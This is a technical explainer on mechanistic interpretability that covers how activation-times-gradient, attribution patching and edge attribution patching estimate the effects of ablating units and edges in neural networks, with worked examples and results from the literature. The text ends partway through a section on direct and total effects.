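# Scoring the units and connections of a neural network by activation times gradient, and where the scores fail

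## Background: units, gradients and what it means for a part to matter

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's output by its internal parts. For a language model, this means finding which numbers inside the network led to one word rather than another, and along which connections. A language model has far too many of these numbers to examine by hand, so researchers usually start by ranking them. One common method scores each number by multiplying it by the gradient of the output with respect to it. To judge such a ranking, we need to know what the parts are, what a gradient is, and what "important" means, and the last of these causes most of the difficulty.

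A *unit* is any internal quantity that can be scored, such as a neuron, an attention head's output, a learned feature or a piece of a weight matrix. Its value on a given input is its *activation*. An *edge* is a connection that carries one unit's activation to another unit or to the output. The *metric* is the single number, computed from the output, that the researcher wants to explain.

### A transformer as a graph

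Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which becomes the starting value of that token's *residual stream*. Every layer then adds to the stream twice, first from an attention block and then from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified:

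middle stream = stream + attention(stream)

next stream = middle stream + MLP(middle stream)

Each block adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the stream's final value is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the blocks added. A unit therefore has an edge to every later block and to the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats these units and edges as a directed acyclic graph, meaning that the edges run forward and never form a loop.

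Attention carries information between tokens. Each block contains several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The *score* between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the head's width. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the total of the exponentials, giving positive *attention weights* that sum to 1. The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. If the scores for two tokens are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and values of 1 and 5 combine to about 1.48 before the output matrix is applied. An earlier unit can therefore alter a head's output through the values or through the weights.

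The MLP handles one token at a time. In older models, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and applies a nonlinear function to it. Many modern models use a gated version with two weighted sums, g and u. The neuron's activation is then SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ). With g = 2 and u = 3, the activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. In both versions, the neuron multiplies its own fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream.

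The network normalises the stream before each block and again before the output. Recent models usually do this with RMSNorm, which divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries. A stream of (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54 and becomes (0.85, 1.13). If the 4 is set to zero, the divisor falls to 2.12, and the unchanged 3 becomes 1.41 instead of 0.85. Removing one unit can therefore change the values that other units pass on, even when no connection runs between them.

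A last matrix turns the final stream into *logits*, one number per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The most common metric is the difference between two logits, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gives a practical reason for preferring a difference: removing units shrinks the stream, the final normalisation then inflates all the logits together, and a shift common to every logit cancels in the subtraction.

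Neurons are awkward units because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rebuilds an activation vector, with some error, as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. The strength of each direction is a feature. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders on the small model Pythia-70M and kept the leftover error, which accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, in the graph as a unit of its own.

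A *transcoder* uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the same activations it takes as input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature contributes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. When the largest version replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the model's top token stayed the same on about half of a set of test prompts.

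### The gradient with respect to an activation

The gradient of a metric m with respect to an activation a, written ∂m/∂a, is the rate at which m changes when a changes by a very small amount. Values computed from a change with it, while all others stay fixed. If the gradient is 3, adding 0.01 to a raises the metric by about 0.03. Training uses gradients with respect to the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the activations vary, a difference Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching*.

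One *backward pass* gives the gradient for every unit at once. Take a unit a = 2 that feeds two others, b = 3a = 6 and c = a² = 4, with the metric m = b + 5c = 26. The pass starts at the output, where ∂m/∂b = 1 and ∂m/∂c = 5. It then moves back one step and adds the effect of a on m through b, which is 1 × 3 = 3, to the effect through c, which is 5 × 2a = 20, giving ∂m/∂a = 23. A larger network just has more of these steps, each reusing the results of the one before. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the full gradient of a single output takes less than six times as many operations as computing the output itself, and typically two to three times as many, however many variables there are.

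The slope is accurate only near the current values. At a constant slope of 23, lowering a from 2 to 0 would reduce the metric by 46, but the actual reduction is 26.

### Ablation and activation patching

The direct way to find out what a unit does is to remove it and rerun the network. *Ablation* does this by replacing the unit's activation with a *baseline* value. The choice of baseline matters because no value naturally counts as "off". Suppose a unit's activation *a* is 5 on the current input, averages 4 over a dataset, and is 1 on a contrasting input, and the metric contains the term 2*a*. Replacing the activation with zero lowers the metric by 10, with the average by 2, and with the contrasting value by 8.

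Replacing a unit's output with zero and replacing it with an average answer different questions. Zero ablation removes everything the unit supplied, including any constant that later units depend on. For this reason, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) objected in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value, and they found its results noisy. They were studying how the 2019 model GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences with other names keeps the constant part, such as the fact that the head outputs a name, and removes the part that varies, which is the specific name.

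*Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input. To find where a model keeps the location of a landmark, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest a pair of prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved value and measures how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. Both prompts are English sentences about where a building stands, so the test doesn't detect units that handle only these shared features. Researchers can also patch activations from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run. The first direction shows which replacements break the original behaviour, and the second shows which restore it.

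The drawback is that every patch needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. It has 32,491 edges if we treat each MLP as one unit, count the query, key and value inputs of each head separately, and include the edges that start at the token vectors or end at the output. If the units are single neurons, with 3,072 in each layer, there are over 600 million pairs of neurons in different layers at one token position.

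Gradient-based estimates take so much less compute than exact patching that they are attractive even to people who distrust them. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, left exact patching of edges out of their GPT-2 small comparisons because it took too much compute, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, ran it on only the two smallest of their four language models. A gradient-based estimate needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all the edges together. Nanda reckons that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as many as the estimate, which takes the equivalent of about four.

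### Four things "important" can mean

Someone who asks whether a unit is important may want to know any of the following.

- Is it *necessary*? Take it out of the working network and see whether the behaviour fails.
- Is it *sufficient*? Put it back into a network where the behaviour is absent and see whether the behaviour returns.
- Would a *slight change* matter? This is the gradient.
- How much of the output is *owed* to it? This asks for a division of the metric among the units.

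Small examples show how much the answers can differ. Suppose units A and B are both 1 on the input of interest and 0 at baseline, and the metric combines them in one of four ways. In each case, the metric is 1 when both units are on and 0 when both are off.

| Metric | Fall when A is removed | Rise when A alone is restored | Slope in A | Share owed to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average: (A + B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
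| AND: the larger of 0 and A + B − 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR: the smaller of 1 and A + B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cap: the smaller of 1 and 2A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the metric is a simple weighted sum, all four questions have the same answer. Under AND, A is necessary but not sufficient, and under OR it is sufficient but not necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two cases to warn that each direction of patching misses something, because breaking the working run one unit at a time finds both inputs of an AND but neither input of an OR, and restoring the broken run does the opposite. In the capped case, A alone produces the metric's value, but the slope is zero because A could fall by nearly half before the metric changed.

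We can measure the values in the first three columns, but no experiment on the AND network gives the 0.5 in the last. Removing A lowers the output by 1, and so does removing B, so the two effects add up to 2 even though the output is only 1. The 0.5 follows from requiring that the shares add up to the metric (a property called *conservation*) and that units with interchangeable roles get equal shares. These requirements are reasonable, but they are conventions for dividing credit, and a different convention would give different shares.

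These questions have different answers in real networks too. Oskin trained a model with the GPT-2 small design and counted 46,080 components at a position, each a neuron or a single channel of an attention head. At the median, 53 of them accounted for 90 per cent of the net direct contribution to the predicted token's logit. Removing the top 13 was enough to change the prediction. A search found sets of eight that still produced the token when every other component at that position was set to zero, while eight random components never did so on any of 115 predictions. The eight largest contributors did so in only 7 per cent of cases, so the components that contribute most are mostly not the ones that suffice.

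The necessary set can also be smaller than the sufficient one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reproducing a behaviour often took many edges, yet ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges destroyed nearly all of the behaviour in each of four models. This result probably differs from Oskin's because the tests were different. Oskin searched for a set that only had to keep the same top token, while the animacy study added edges in order of their scores and measured how much of the metric was recovered.

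### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A *circuit* is a small set of units and edges said to carry out a particular behaviour. Two ratios test the claim, and they carry the questions of sufficiency and necessity over from single units to sets. Write m(N) for the metric of the full network, m(C) for its value with everything outside the circuit ablated, m(rest) for its value with the circuit itself ablated, and m(∅) for its value with everything ablated. Then

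faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0 (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). The name "completeness" is confusing because lower is better. If the full network scores 4, the empty network 0.5, the circuit alone 3.65 and the rest of the network alone 0.85, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

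Either ratio can be misleading on its own. In the OR network, a circuit containing only A has a perfect faithfulness of 1, and only its completeness, also 1, shows that B is sufficient too. In the AND network, the same circuit has a perfect completeness of 0, but its faithfulness is also 0. Marks and colleagues could eliminate Pythia-70M's performance at matching verbs to subjects by ablating just a few nodes of their circuits, so a completeness near zero is weak evidence that a circuit contains all the relevant parts.

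Wang and colleagues, who introduced both criteria for language-model circuits in 2022, also proposed a stricter one called completeness. It requires the circuit and the full network to perform alike after any subset of the circuit is removed from both. Their 26-head circuit reached 87 per cent of the full network's logit difference of 3.56, but a deliberate search found subsets whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart. A circuit of that size has too many subsets to check them all, and the simpler ratio has since become common. Some researchers avoid using a circuit's complement. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests sufficiency by swapping a component's activations between a singular and a plural sentence and checking whether the predicted verb changes to match, on the grounds that a circuit's complement is hard to define, especially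 for a single component.

Both ratios also depend on the choice of baseline. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method can change faithfulness scores a great deal, and concluded that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. Oskin found that the choice made little difference when testing necessity, since zero, average and resampled replacements changed predictions at rates within seven percentage points of one another, but warns that it matters a great deal for sufficiency. That makes sense, because a sufficiency test replaces almost the whole network, while a necessity test replaces only a few units.

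A high score does not mean that a circuit is the only one that can perform the task. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five models, varying only how common the tokens were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits had different edges but functioned almost identically. Edges found on rare tokens also helped on common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

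## Activation times gradient as an estimate of removing a unit

Ablation needs a separate run for each unit. One backward pass gives the gradients for all units, but a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Multiplying each unit's gradient by the change that ablation would make to its activation estimates the effect of ablating that unit, without a separate run for each one.

### The Taylor expansion

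Take a unit with activation a, and suppose ablation would set it to the baseline b. Write m(a) for the metric as a function of this one activation, so that later units respond when a changes and all the others keep their values. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve m with its tangent line at a:

m(b) ≈ m(a) + (b − a) × ∂m/∂a

Rearranging gives the amount by which the metric falls when b replaces a:

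m(a) − m(b) ≈ (a − b) × ∂m/∂a

The right-hand side is the *activation-times-gradient score*. The name describes the most common case, b = 0, where the score is a × ∂m/∂a. If the unit is a vector, such as an attention head's output, we multiply each entry's difference by that entry's gradient and add the products.

The estimate is exact when the metric is linear in the unit. If m = ka + c, the gradient is k everywhere and both sides equal k(a − b). For a curved metric, Taylor's theorem gives the error as well:

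m(a) − m(b) = (a − b) × ∂m/∂a − ½(a − b)² × m″(ξ)

Here m″ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, and ξ is some value between a and b. In the earlier example with a = 2 and m = 3a + 5a², the slope is 23 and the second derivative is 10 everywhere. The score for setting a to zero is 46, and subtracting the error term of 20 leaves the true fall of 26. If the baseline is 1 instead, the change in a is half as large, so the score halves to 23 and the error term drops to a quarter of its size, 5, which leaves a true fall of 18.

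The estimate is therefore more reliable for small changes than for large ones. In practice, Nanda found it decent for small activations such as head outputs and bad for a whole residual stream. It can be rough even for small activations. Syed and colleagues compared estimated with exact patching effects on the edges of a small model that completes Python docstrings. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects, which were about half the size of the estimated ones. When they gradually moved the activation on one edge with a badly wrong estimate towards its replacement value, the metric rose less and less steeply, so the initial slope overstated the total change.

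The metric also needs a nonzero slope where the gradient is taken. Some researchers measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence, which is how far the patched output probabilities lie from the original ones. It is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so the unpatched network is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Every unit then scores zero, regardless of its effect on the output. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using metrics such as the logit difference.

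### Why neither factor is enough alone

Consider a metric with three units:

m = 0.1a₁ + 2a₂ + 5a₃

On the current input the activations are 10, 1 and 0, so the metric is 3.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Score with all baselines at 0 | Score with a₃'s baseline at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a₃ | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

Activation alone ranks a₁ first, gradient alone ranks a₃ first, and their product ranks a₂ first. Because this metric is linear, the product exactly equals the drop in the metric when a unit is set to zero, which is 1 for a₁, 2 for a₂ and 0 for a₃.

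The activation of a₁ is large, but the output hardly depends on it. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each unit, which activation alone does not. Ranking units by activation alone is still common because it needs no backward pass. Zhang and colleagues recommend it only as a first screen, since a later layer may cancel a strongly active feature.

The gradient alone has the opposite fault. It gives a₃ the highest score, even though a₃ contributes nothing to the metric's present value of 3. That score is still useful to someone who wants to change the network's behaviour, because raising a₃ would be the most effective way to increase the metric.

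Another reason to prefer the product is that rescaling a neuron's weights can change its activation and gradient without changing what the network computes. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero, so if we double the weights and bias going into a ReLU neuron and halve the weights going out, the network computes the same function as before. The neuron's activation doubles and its gradient halves, so a ranking by either one could change, but their product stays the same.

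### Baselines, silent units and signs

With a zero baseline, a silent unit always scores zero, since a − b = 0 whatever the gradient is. This is correct if we want to know the effect of setting the unit to zero, because it is already zero. But if the unit is normally active and we want to know how much its silence matters on this input, the baseline should be its usual value. Suppose a₃ is usually 1. Its score is then (0 − 1) × 5 = −5, the largest in magnitude of the three units. This means that the metric is an estimated 5 lower than it would be if a₃ had its usual value.

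*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a silent unit that carries information. On a reference input, a ReLU unit has an activation of 2 and the network's output is 0.5. On the actual input, both of the network's inputs are −1, the unit's activation is 0, and the output is 0.1. If the output is linear in the unit, the slope is 0.2, and a baseline of 2 gives a score of (0 − 2) × 0.2 = −0.4, which is the whole change in the output.

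However, the two inputs that turned the unit off both score zero, whatever their baselines, because a ReLU that is off passes no gradient back. Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, replaces the ReLU's gradient with the difference between its output and its reference output, divided by the difference between its input and its reference input. In the example, DeepLIFT assigns about −0.13 to one input and −0.27 to the other.

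A positive score means that the metric is higher with the unit at its current value than at its baseline, so ablating the unit should lower the metric. A negative score means the opposite. The sign of the activation doesn't determine the sign of the score, because a strongly active unit can have a negative gradient.

Published formulas differ in sign. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the original activation from its replacement, so it estimates the change that patching causes, which has the opposite sign to the score used here. If the metric is a loss, which training minimizes, a positive score marks a unit that makes the network perform worse.

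### Where the score came from

The product is much older than transformers. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1989) wanted to shrink trained networks by deleting the least useful units. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this takes a pass through the training data for every unit, so they approximated it. They multiplied the unit's output by a coefficient α, with α = 1 in the normal network and α = 0 when the unit is removed, and estimated the relevance as −∂E/∂α at α = 1, where E is the error. By the chain rule, ∂E/∂α there equals the unit's activation times the gradient of E with respect to that activation. The minus sign is there because a useful unit lowers the error.

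One of their tests used a network with four inputs, the first of which was enough to give the right answer every time. The second and third were only correlated with the answer, but training still gave them sizeable weights (1.23 and 0.83, against 3.15 for the first). Removing the inputs one at a time showed that only the first mattered, with a relevance of 5.36. The estimate was also clearly highest for the first input, at 0.46, and within 0.03 of zero for the others, but 0.46 is less than a tenth of the measured relevance.

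Mozer and Smolensky also ran into the flat-metric problem. In another network, one hidden unit handled 15 of 16 cases and a second handled the exception. With the usual squared error, the estimates were 0.029 for the first unit and 0.033 for the second, which wrongly ranked the second as more important. This happened because squared error is almost flat once the output is close to its target. Absolute error has no such flat region, and with it the estimates were 1.49 and 0.17.

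Later work on pruning derived the same product from the Taylor expansion. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1990, kept only the second-order term, on the grounds that training pushes the average gradient to zero. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) instead used the absolute value of the first-order term, arguing that this term can average zero over many examples and still be large on individual ones.

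To test the criterion, they took VGG-16, an image network fine-tuned to recognise 200 species of birds, removed each of its 4,224 channels in turn and measured the change in loss. They then compared the resulting ranking with those from scores that take less computation. Within layers, the rank correlation with true removal was 0.73 for activation times gradient, 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage, 0.56 for average activation and 0.27 for weight size. For AlexNet, an older network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, activation times gradient reached 0.58, the same as Optimal Brain Damage and barely better than weight size (0.57), which uses no data. Average activation reached 0.09, so multiplying by the gradient improved on activation alone in both networks.

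Comparing channels from different layers of VGG-16 was harder. The correlation was only 0.14 until Molchanov and colleagues rescaled the scores within each layer, which raised it to 0.73. The low correlation was probably partly due to averaging the product over the positions in a channel. The Taylor estimate for removing a whole channel is the sum over positions, and channels in late layers have far fewer positions than those in early layers, so averaging divides the estimates by very different numbers.

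They also tested whether the sign should count in pruning. The network kept more accuracy when they first deleted the channels with the smallest absolute effect on the loss than when they first deleted the channels whose removal lowered it. Each removal that looked beneficial by itself still disturbed the network, and the disturbances accumulated. Magnitude is therefore a better guide to what can safely be removed, though the sign is still useful for explaining an output.

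In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar and colleagues discussed the same product for a network's inputs, calling it "gradient times input". They also showed that layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the output among units layer by layer, reduces to this product in networks built from ReLUs and other piecewise linear functions, provided the division includes the bias terms. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje later gave DeepLIFT an option to treat positive and negative contributions separately. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) calls the score "actgrad" for internal units and notes that it is SNIP, an existing pruning score, with activations in place of weights.

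### Attribution patching

Nanda's *attribution patching* uses the product to approximate activation patching in language models. Each unit's baseline is its activation on a second prompt, so the score estimates the effect of copying that activation into the run on the first prompt.

The backward pass can start from either prompt, and the choice affects the estimate. Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt to estimate how much a clean activation restores the right answer. Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean prompt to estimate how much damage a corrupted activation does. For the curve m = 3a + 5a² between 2 and 0, the gradient at 2 gives an estimate of 46 and the gradient at 0 gives 6, while the true difference is 26. The average of the two estimates is exact for this curve. The method of *integrated gradients* is based on averaging gradients along the way from baseline to activation.

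Because each estimate is a sum of products, the scores of all the heads in one attention layer add up to the score of the layer. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because part of an earlier head's effect may pass through a later head, and adding both scores would count that part twice.

Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check by exact patching. Kramár and colleagues turned this into a procedure that ranks units by the absolute size of the estimate, then patches them exactly from the top of the list down. Scoring a unit too low is therefore a much worse mistake than scoring it too high, because the unit may end up so far down the list that nobody ever tests it, whereas too high a score wastes only one forward pass.

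On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 2022 model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to score. Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on models with up to 12 billion parameters. It found the most important units with less compute than every alternative they tried except their own corrected version of it.

### Contributions and activations in image networks

If the gradient adds useful information, groups of units chosen by their contributions should control a network better than groups chosen by their activations. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) tested this on the image classifier ResNet-50 in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. For each of 50,000 ImageNet images, they computed how much every hidden unit contributed to the logit of the network's top class, then summed the contributions within each channel. Their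 main results use integrated gradients with ten steps, because they found activation times gradient prone to noisy fluctuations. Integrated gradients took 293 milliseconds per image, compared with 93 for activation times gradient.

In every layer, fewer channels made substantial contributions than were substantially active, and the contributions became more concentrated with depth. Activations in this network are never negative, but highly active channels often made negative contributions to the top class. In early layers, channels with strong positive contributions at some places in the image tended to have strong negative contributions at others. This tendency was weaker in later layers.

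Melander and colleagues then trained one sparse autoencoder on the contributions and another on the activations, to find groups of channels that tend to act together. The groups based on contributions matched the image classes more closely. This result is weaker than it looks, because the contributions were computed using the gradient of the predicted class's logit, so they already contained information about the class.

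The ablation test is better evidence. For each class, it took the group most correlated with that class and removed either the group's main channels or all channels except those. For "black widow", removing 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching groups, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only selected channels produced a network that accurately recognised that class and no others. Over all 1,000 classes, eliminating a class took fewer channels when the groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations.

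The advantage also appeared in a vision transformer, although the effects were weaker. In the deeper half of that network, removing the residual-stream channels most active for a class harmed other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these channels represent a class but oppose it in the output. A ranking by activation would put such channels at the top, and only the sign of their contribution would show that they oppose the class.

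These experiments support using the gradient along with the activation, but they provide less evidence about how accurate the one-step estimate is, because most used ten steps. Melander and colleagues have timed the method on a language model, Gemma-3n, but have not yet used it to analyse one.

### Steering as the source of the change

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) takes the difference a − b from *steering* rather than from ablation or a second prompt. Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The researchers added vectors for concepts such as "bread" at layer 37 of the 62-layer model Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model said yes in a little under 40 per cent of trials with an injection and never in trials without one. The researchers wanted to know which internal features turned the injection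 into a "yes".

They considered two simple rankings. One uses the rate at which a feature's activation A changes with the steering strength s, and the other uses the gradient of the metric with respect to A. The two lists overlapped only partly. Some features respond strongly to steering, but later layers filter out their effect. Others have a strong influence on the answer but don't respond to steering at all, for instance because they come before the layer where the vector enters. *Steering attribution* multiplies the two rates, and by the chain rule the products add up to the total effect of steering:

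∂m/∂s = sum over features of (∂m/∂A × ∂A/∂s)

The sum is correct only if the features form what the study calls a complete cut, meaning that every path from the steering vector to the output passes through one of them and none lies downstream of another. Sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream at one layer qualify if we also include the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Since the steering was strong and the slopes changed as its strength increased, the researchers added up the products over the whole range from zero to full strength.

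The choice of baseline can change the sign of a score. Suppose a feature pushes the model towards "No", so that the gradient of the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit with respect to the feature's activation is −0.5, and steering lowers that activation from 4 to 1. With a baseline of zero, the feature scores 1 × −0.5 = −0.5 on the steered run and seems to work slightly against detection. With its unsteered activation as the baseline, it scores (1 − 4) × −0.5 = +1.5, because steering promotes "Yes" by lowering the feature's activation.

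The most prominent feature in the study behaves like this one. It belongs to the MLP at layer 45, is most active without steering, and weakens as steering grows. Steering attribution also identified layer 45 as the main MLP layer, and so did ablation. Replacing that MLP's steered output with its unsteered average cut detection from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent, the largest drop for any MLP. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promoted "No" to their unsteered values cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

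They had chosen those 200 features with a simpler product, the feature's activation times the amount by which its output vector directly promotes one answer over the other. They also used this product to pick the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes", but ablating these made no meaningful difference to detection. The product includes only what a feature adds directly to the output and omits its effects through later units.

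## From units to edges: direct and total effects

A ranking of units doesn't show how they are connected. Take a network in which u = 2, w = 3u = 6 and v = u + 4w = 26, with the metric m = 0.5v = 13. With zero baselines, u scores 13, w scores 12 and v scores 13. Each score correctly predicts how much m drops when we remove that unit alone, but we need scores for the edges to see that u acts on v almost entirely through w.

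Researchers use two kinds of edge score. One estimates how much the metric would change if we cut the edge. The other estimates how much of the receiving unit's activation comes from the sending unit, regardless of whether the receiver affects the output. They are easy to confuse because both multiply an activation by a gradient.

### Edge attribution patching

To patch a single edge exactly, we replace what the sender passes to one receiver and let every other receiver keep the original value. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the result:

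EAP score = (sender's activation − its baseline) × gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input

If the edge has a weight, the sender's activation here means the weighted activation that reaches the receiver. The gradient on the right is the gradient of the metric, so an edge into a unit that has no effect on the metric scores zero, however strong the signal it carries.

The gradient at a receiver's input is enough to score every edge into it because that input, the residual stream, is the sum of the senders' contributions. Increasing one sender's contribution by 0.01 has the same effect on the receiver as increasing the total by 0.01, so every edge into a receiver has the same gradient. An ordinary backward pass computes these gradients, and scoring each edge then takes only one dot product.

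In the example, v receives 2 from u and 24 from w, and the gradient at its input is 0.5, so these edges score 1 and 12. The edge from u to w carries 6, and the gradient at w's input is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so this edge scores 12. The two edges leaving u score 1 and 12, which add up to u's score of 13, so most of u's effect passes through w.

We can also compute unit scores from edge scores. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the absolute scores of a unit's edges, so a unit whose edges have large positive and negative scores still ranks high.

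Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks for which other researchers had worked out circuits by hand. They used GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John task and for a task in which the model has to name a later year than the one it has just read. The third was the docstring task. They mainly compared EAP with ACDC, a 2023 method that patches edges exactly and removes those with little effect. At every cut-off, they counted how many edges each method kept from the known circuit and how many from outside it. EAP did best on both GPT-2 tasks, and a version of ACDC did best on docstrings. On the Mary-and-John task, only six edges from outside the known circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25.

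EAP beat ACDC, which uses exact patching, even though EAP's estimates on the docstring task matched the exact effects poorly. This is less surprising given that the test considered only which edges ranked highest, and compared them with hand-made circuits that Syed and colleagues themselves call imperfect. ACDC was still useful as a second step, since running it on the edges that EAP had kept recovered the docstring circuit better than EAP alone.

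*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) checked a result from gradient-based scores without using hand-made circuits, by ablating every edge of GPT-2 directly. The result concerned two tasks, the Mary-and-John task and sequence completion. With direct ablation, the sequence circuit had a faithfulness of −0.15 on the Mary-and-John task, and the Mary-and-John circuit had a faithfulness of 0.14 on sequence completion. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks reached 0.84 on the Mary-and-John task and 0.46 on sequence completion. EAP had given the same ordering. The study did not repeat the check on its larger models, which have about a million edges each.

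Scoring edges can also produce much better circuits than scoring units. The MIB benchmark measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. Arora and colleagues compiled figures for Llama 3.1 in which random circuits averaged 0.74, attribution patching of whole units (attention heads and MLPs) 0.45, and EAP 0.08. Keeping a whole head means keeping all its edges, including those irrelevant to the task, which probably explains much of the gap.

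### How much of one unit comes from another

The other kind of edge score puts the receiver's activation in the place of the metric:

unit-to-unit score = sender's activation × gradient of the receiver's activation with respect to the sender's

The unit-to-unit score doesn't involve the output, so the scores into v would be the same even if v had no effect on the metric. That makes the score a poor guide to which edges matter for a behaviour, but the right one for finding out what makes a particular unit active.

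For transcoder features, we can often compute the score without a backward pass. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, start from the fact that an active feature's activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the stream, plus a constant. Since the stream is a sum, an earlier feature at the same token contributes

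sender's activation × (sender's decoder vector · receiver's encoder vector)

apart from a scaling factor for normalisation. If the sender's activation is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. Only the activation depends on the input. The dot product comes from the weights, so it describes the connection on every input.

Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same idea to the edges from the token vectors. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first layer, they computed how much each token in the vocabulary would directly contribute to it. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish surnames. They could form this hypothesis without running the model on any text.

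Units can also be pieces of weight matrices, as well as features or neurons. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. A piece's activation is the strength of its input along the direction it reads. Their edge score multiplies the sender's activation by the receiver's gradient and by a factor for whether the network needs the sender on that input. The score has no factor for how much the receiver matters, so before drawing a graph they removed the pieces that were unimportant for the prediction they wanted to explain.

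In one of their prompts, "The princess lost her crown", the model has to predict "her". They followed the largest edges backwards from the output. The largest positive edge into "her" came from a piece of the attention output matrix in the last layer, and removing that piece changed the model's top prediction to "his". This piece received large contributions from the position of the word "princess". One of these contributions came through a value piece in the same layer, whose largest sender was in the first layer's MLP. The edge between those two skips the two layers between them, as edges in a residual stream often do.

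### Stop-gradient and the direct effect

When an edge skips layers, the sender may also affect the receiver through units in the skipped layers, and the ordinary gradient adds both routes together. In the example, the gradient of v with respect to u is 1 along the direct edge plus 3 × 4 = 12 through w, so u's score into v is 2 × 13 = 26. The score of w is 6 × 4 = 24. The two scores sum to 50, although v is only 26, because the 24 that u contributes through w is counted in both.

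The *total effect* of u on v includes every path between them. We measure it by setting u to zero and letting w change, which lowers v by 26. The *direct effect* excludes all paths through other scored units. We measure it by setting u to zero while holding w at 6, which lowers v by 2.

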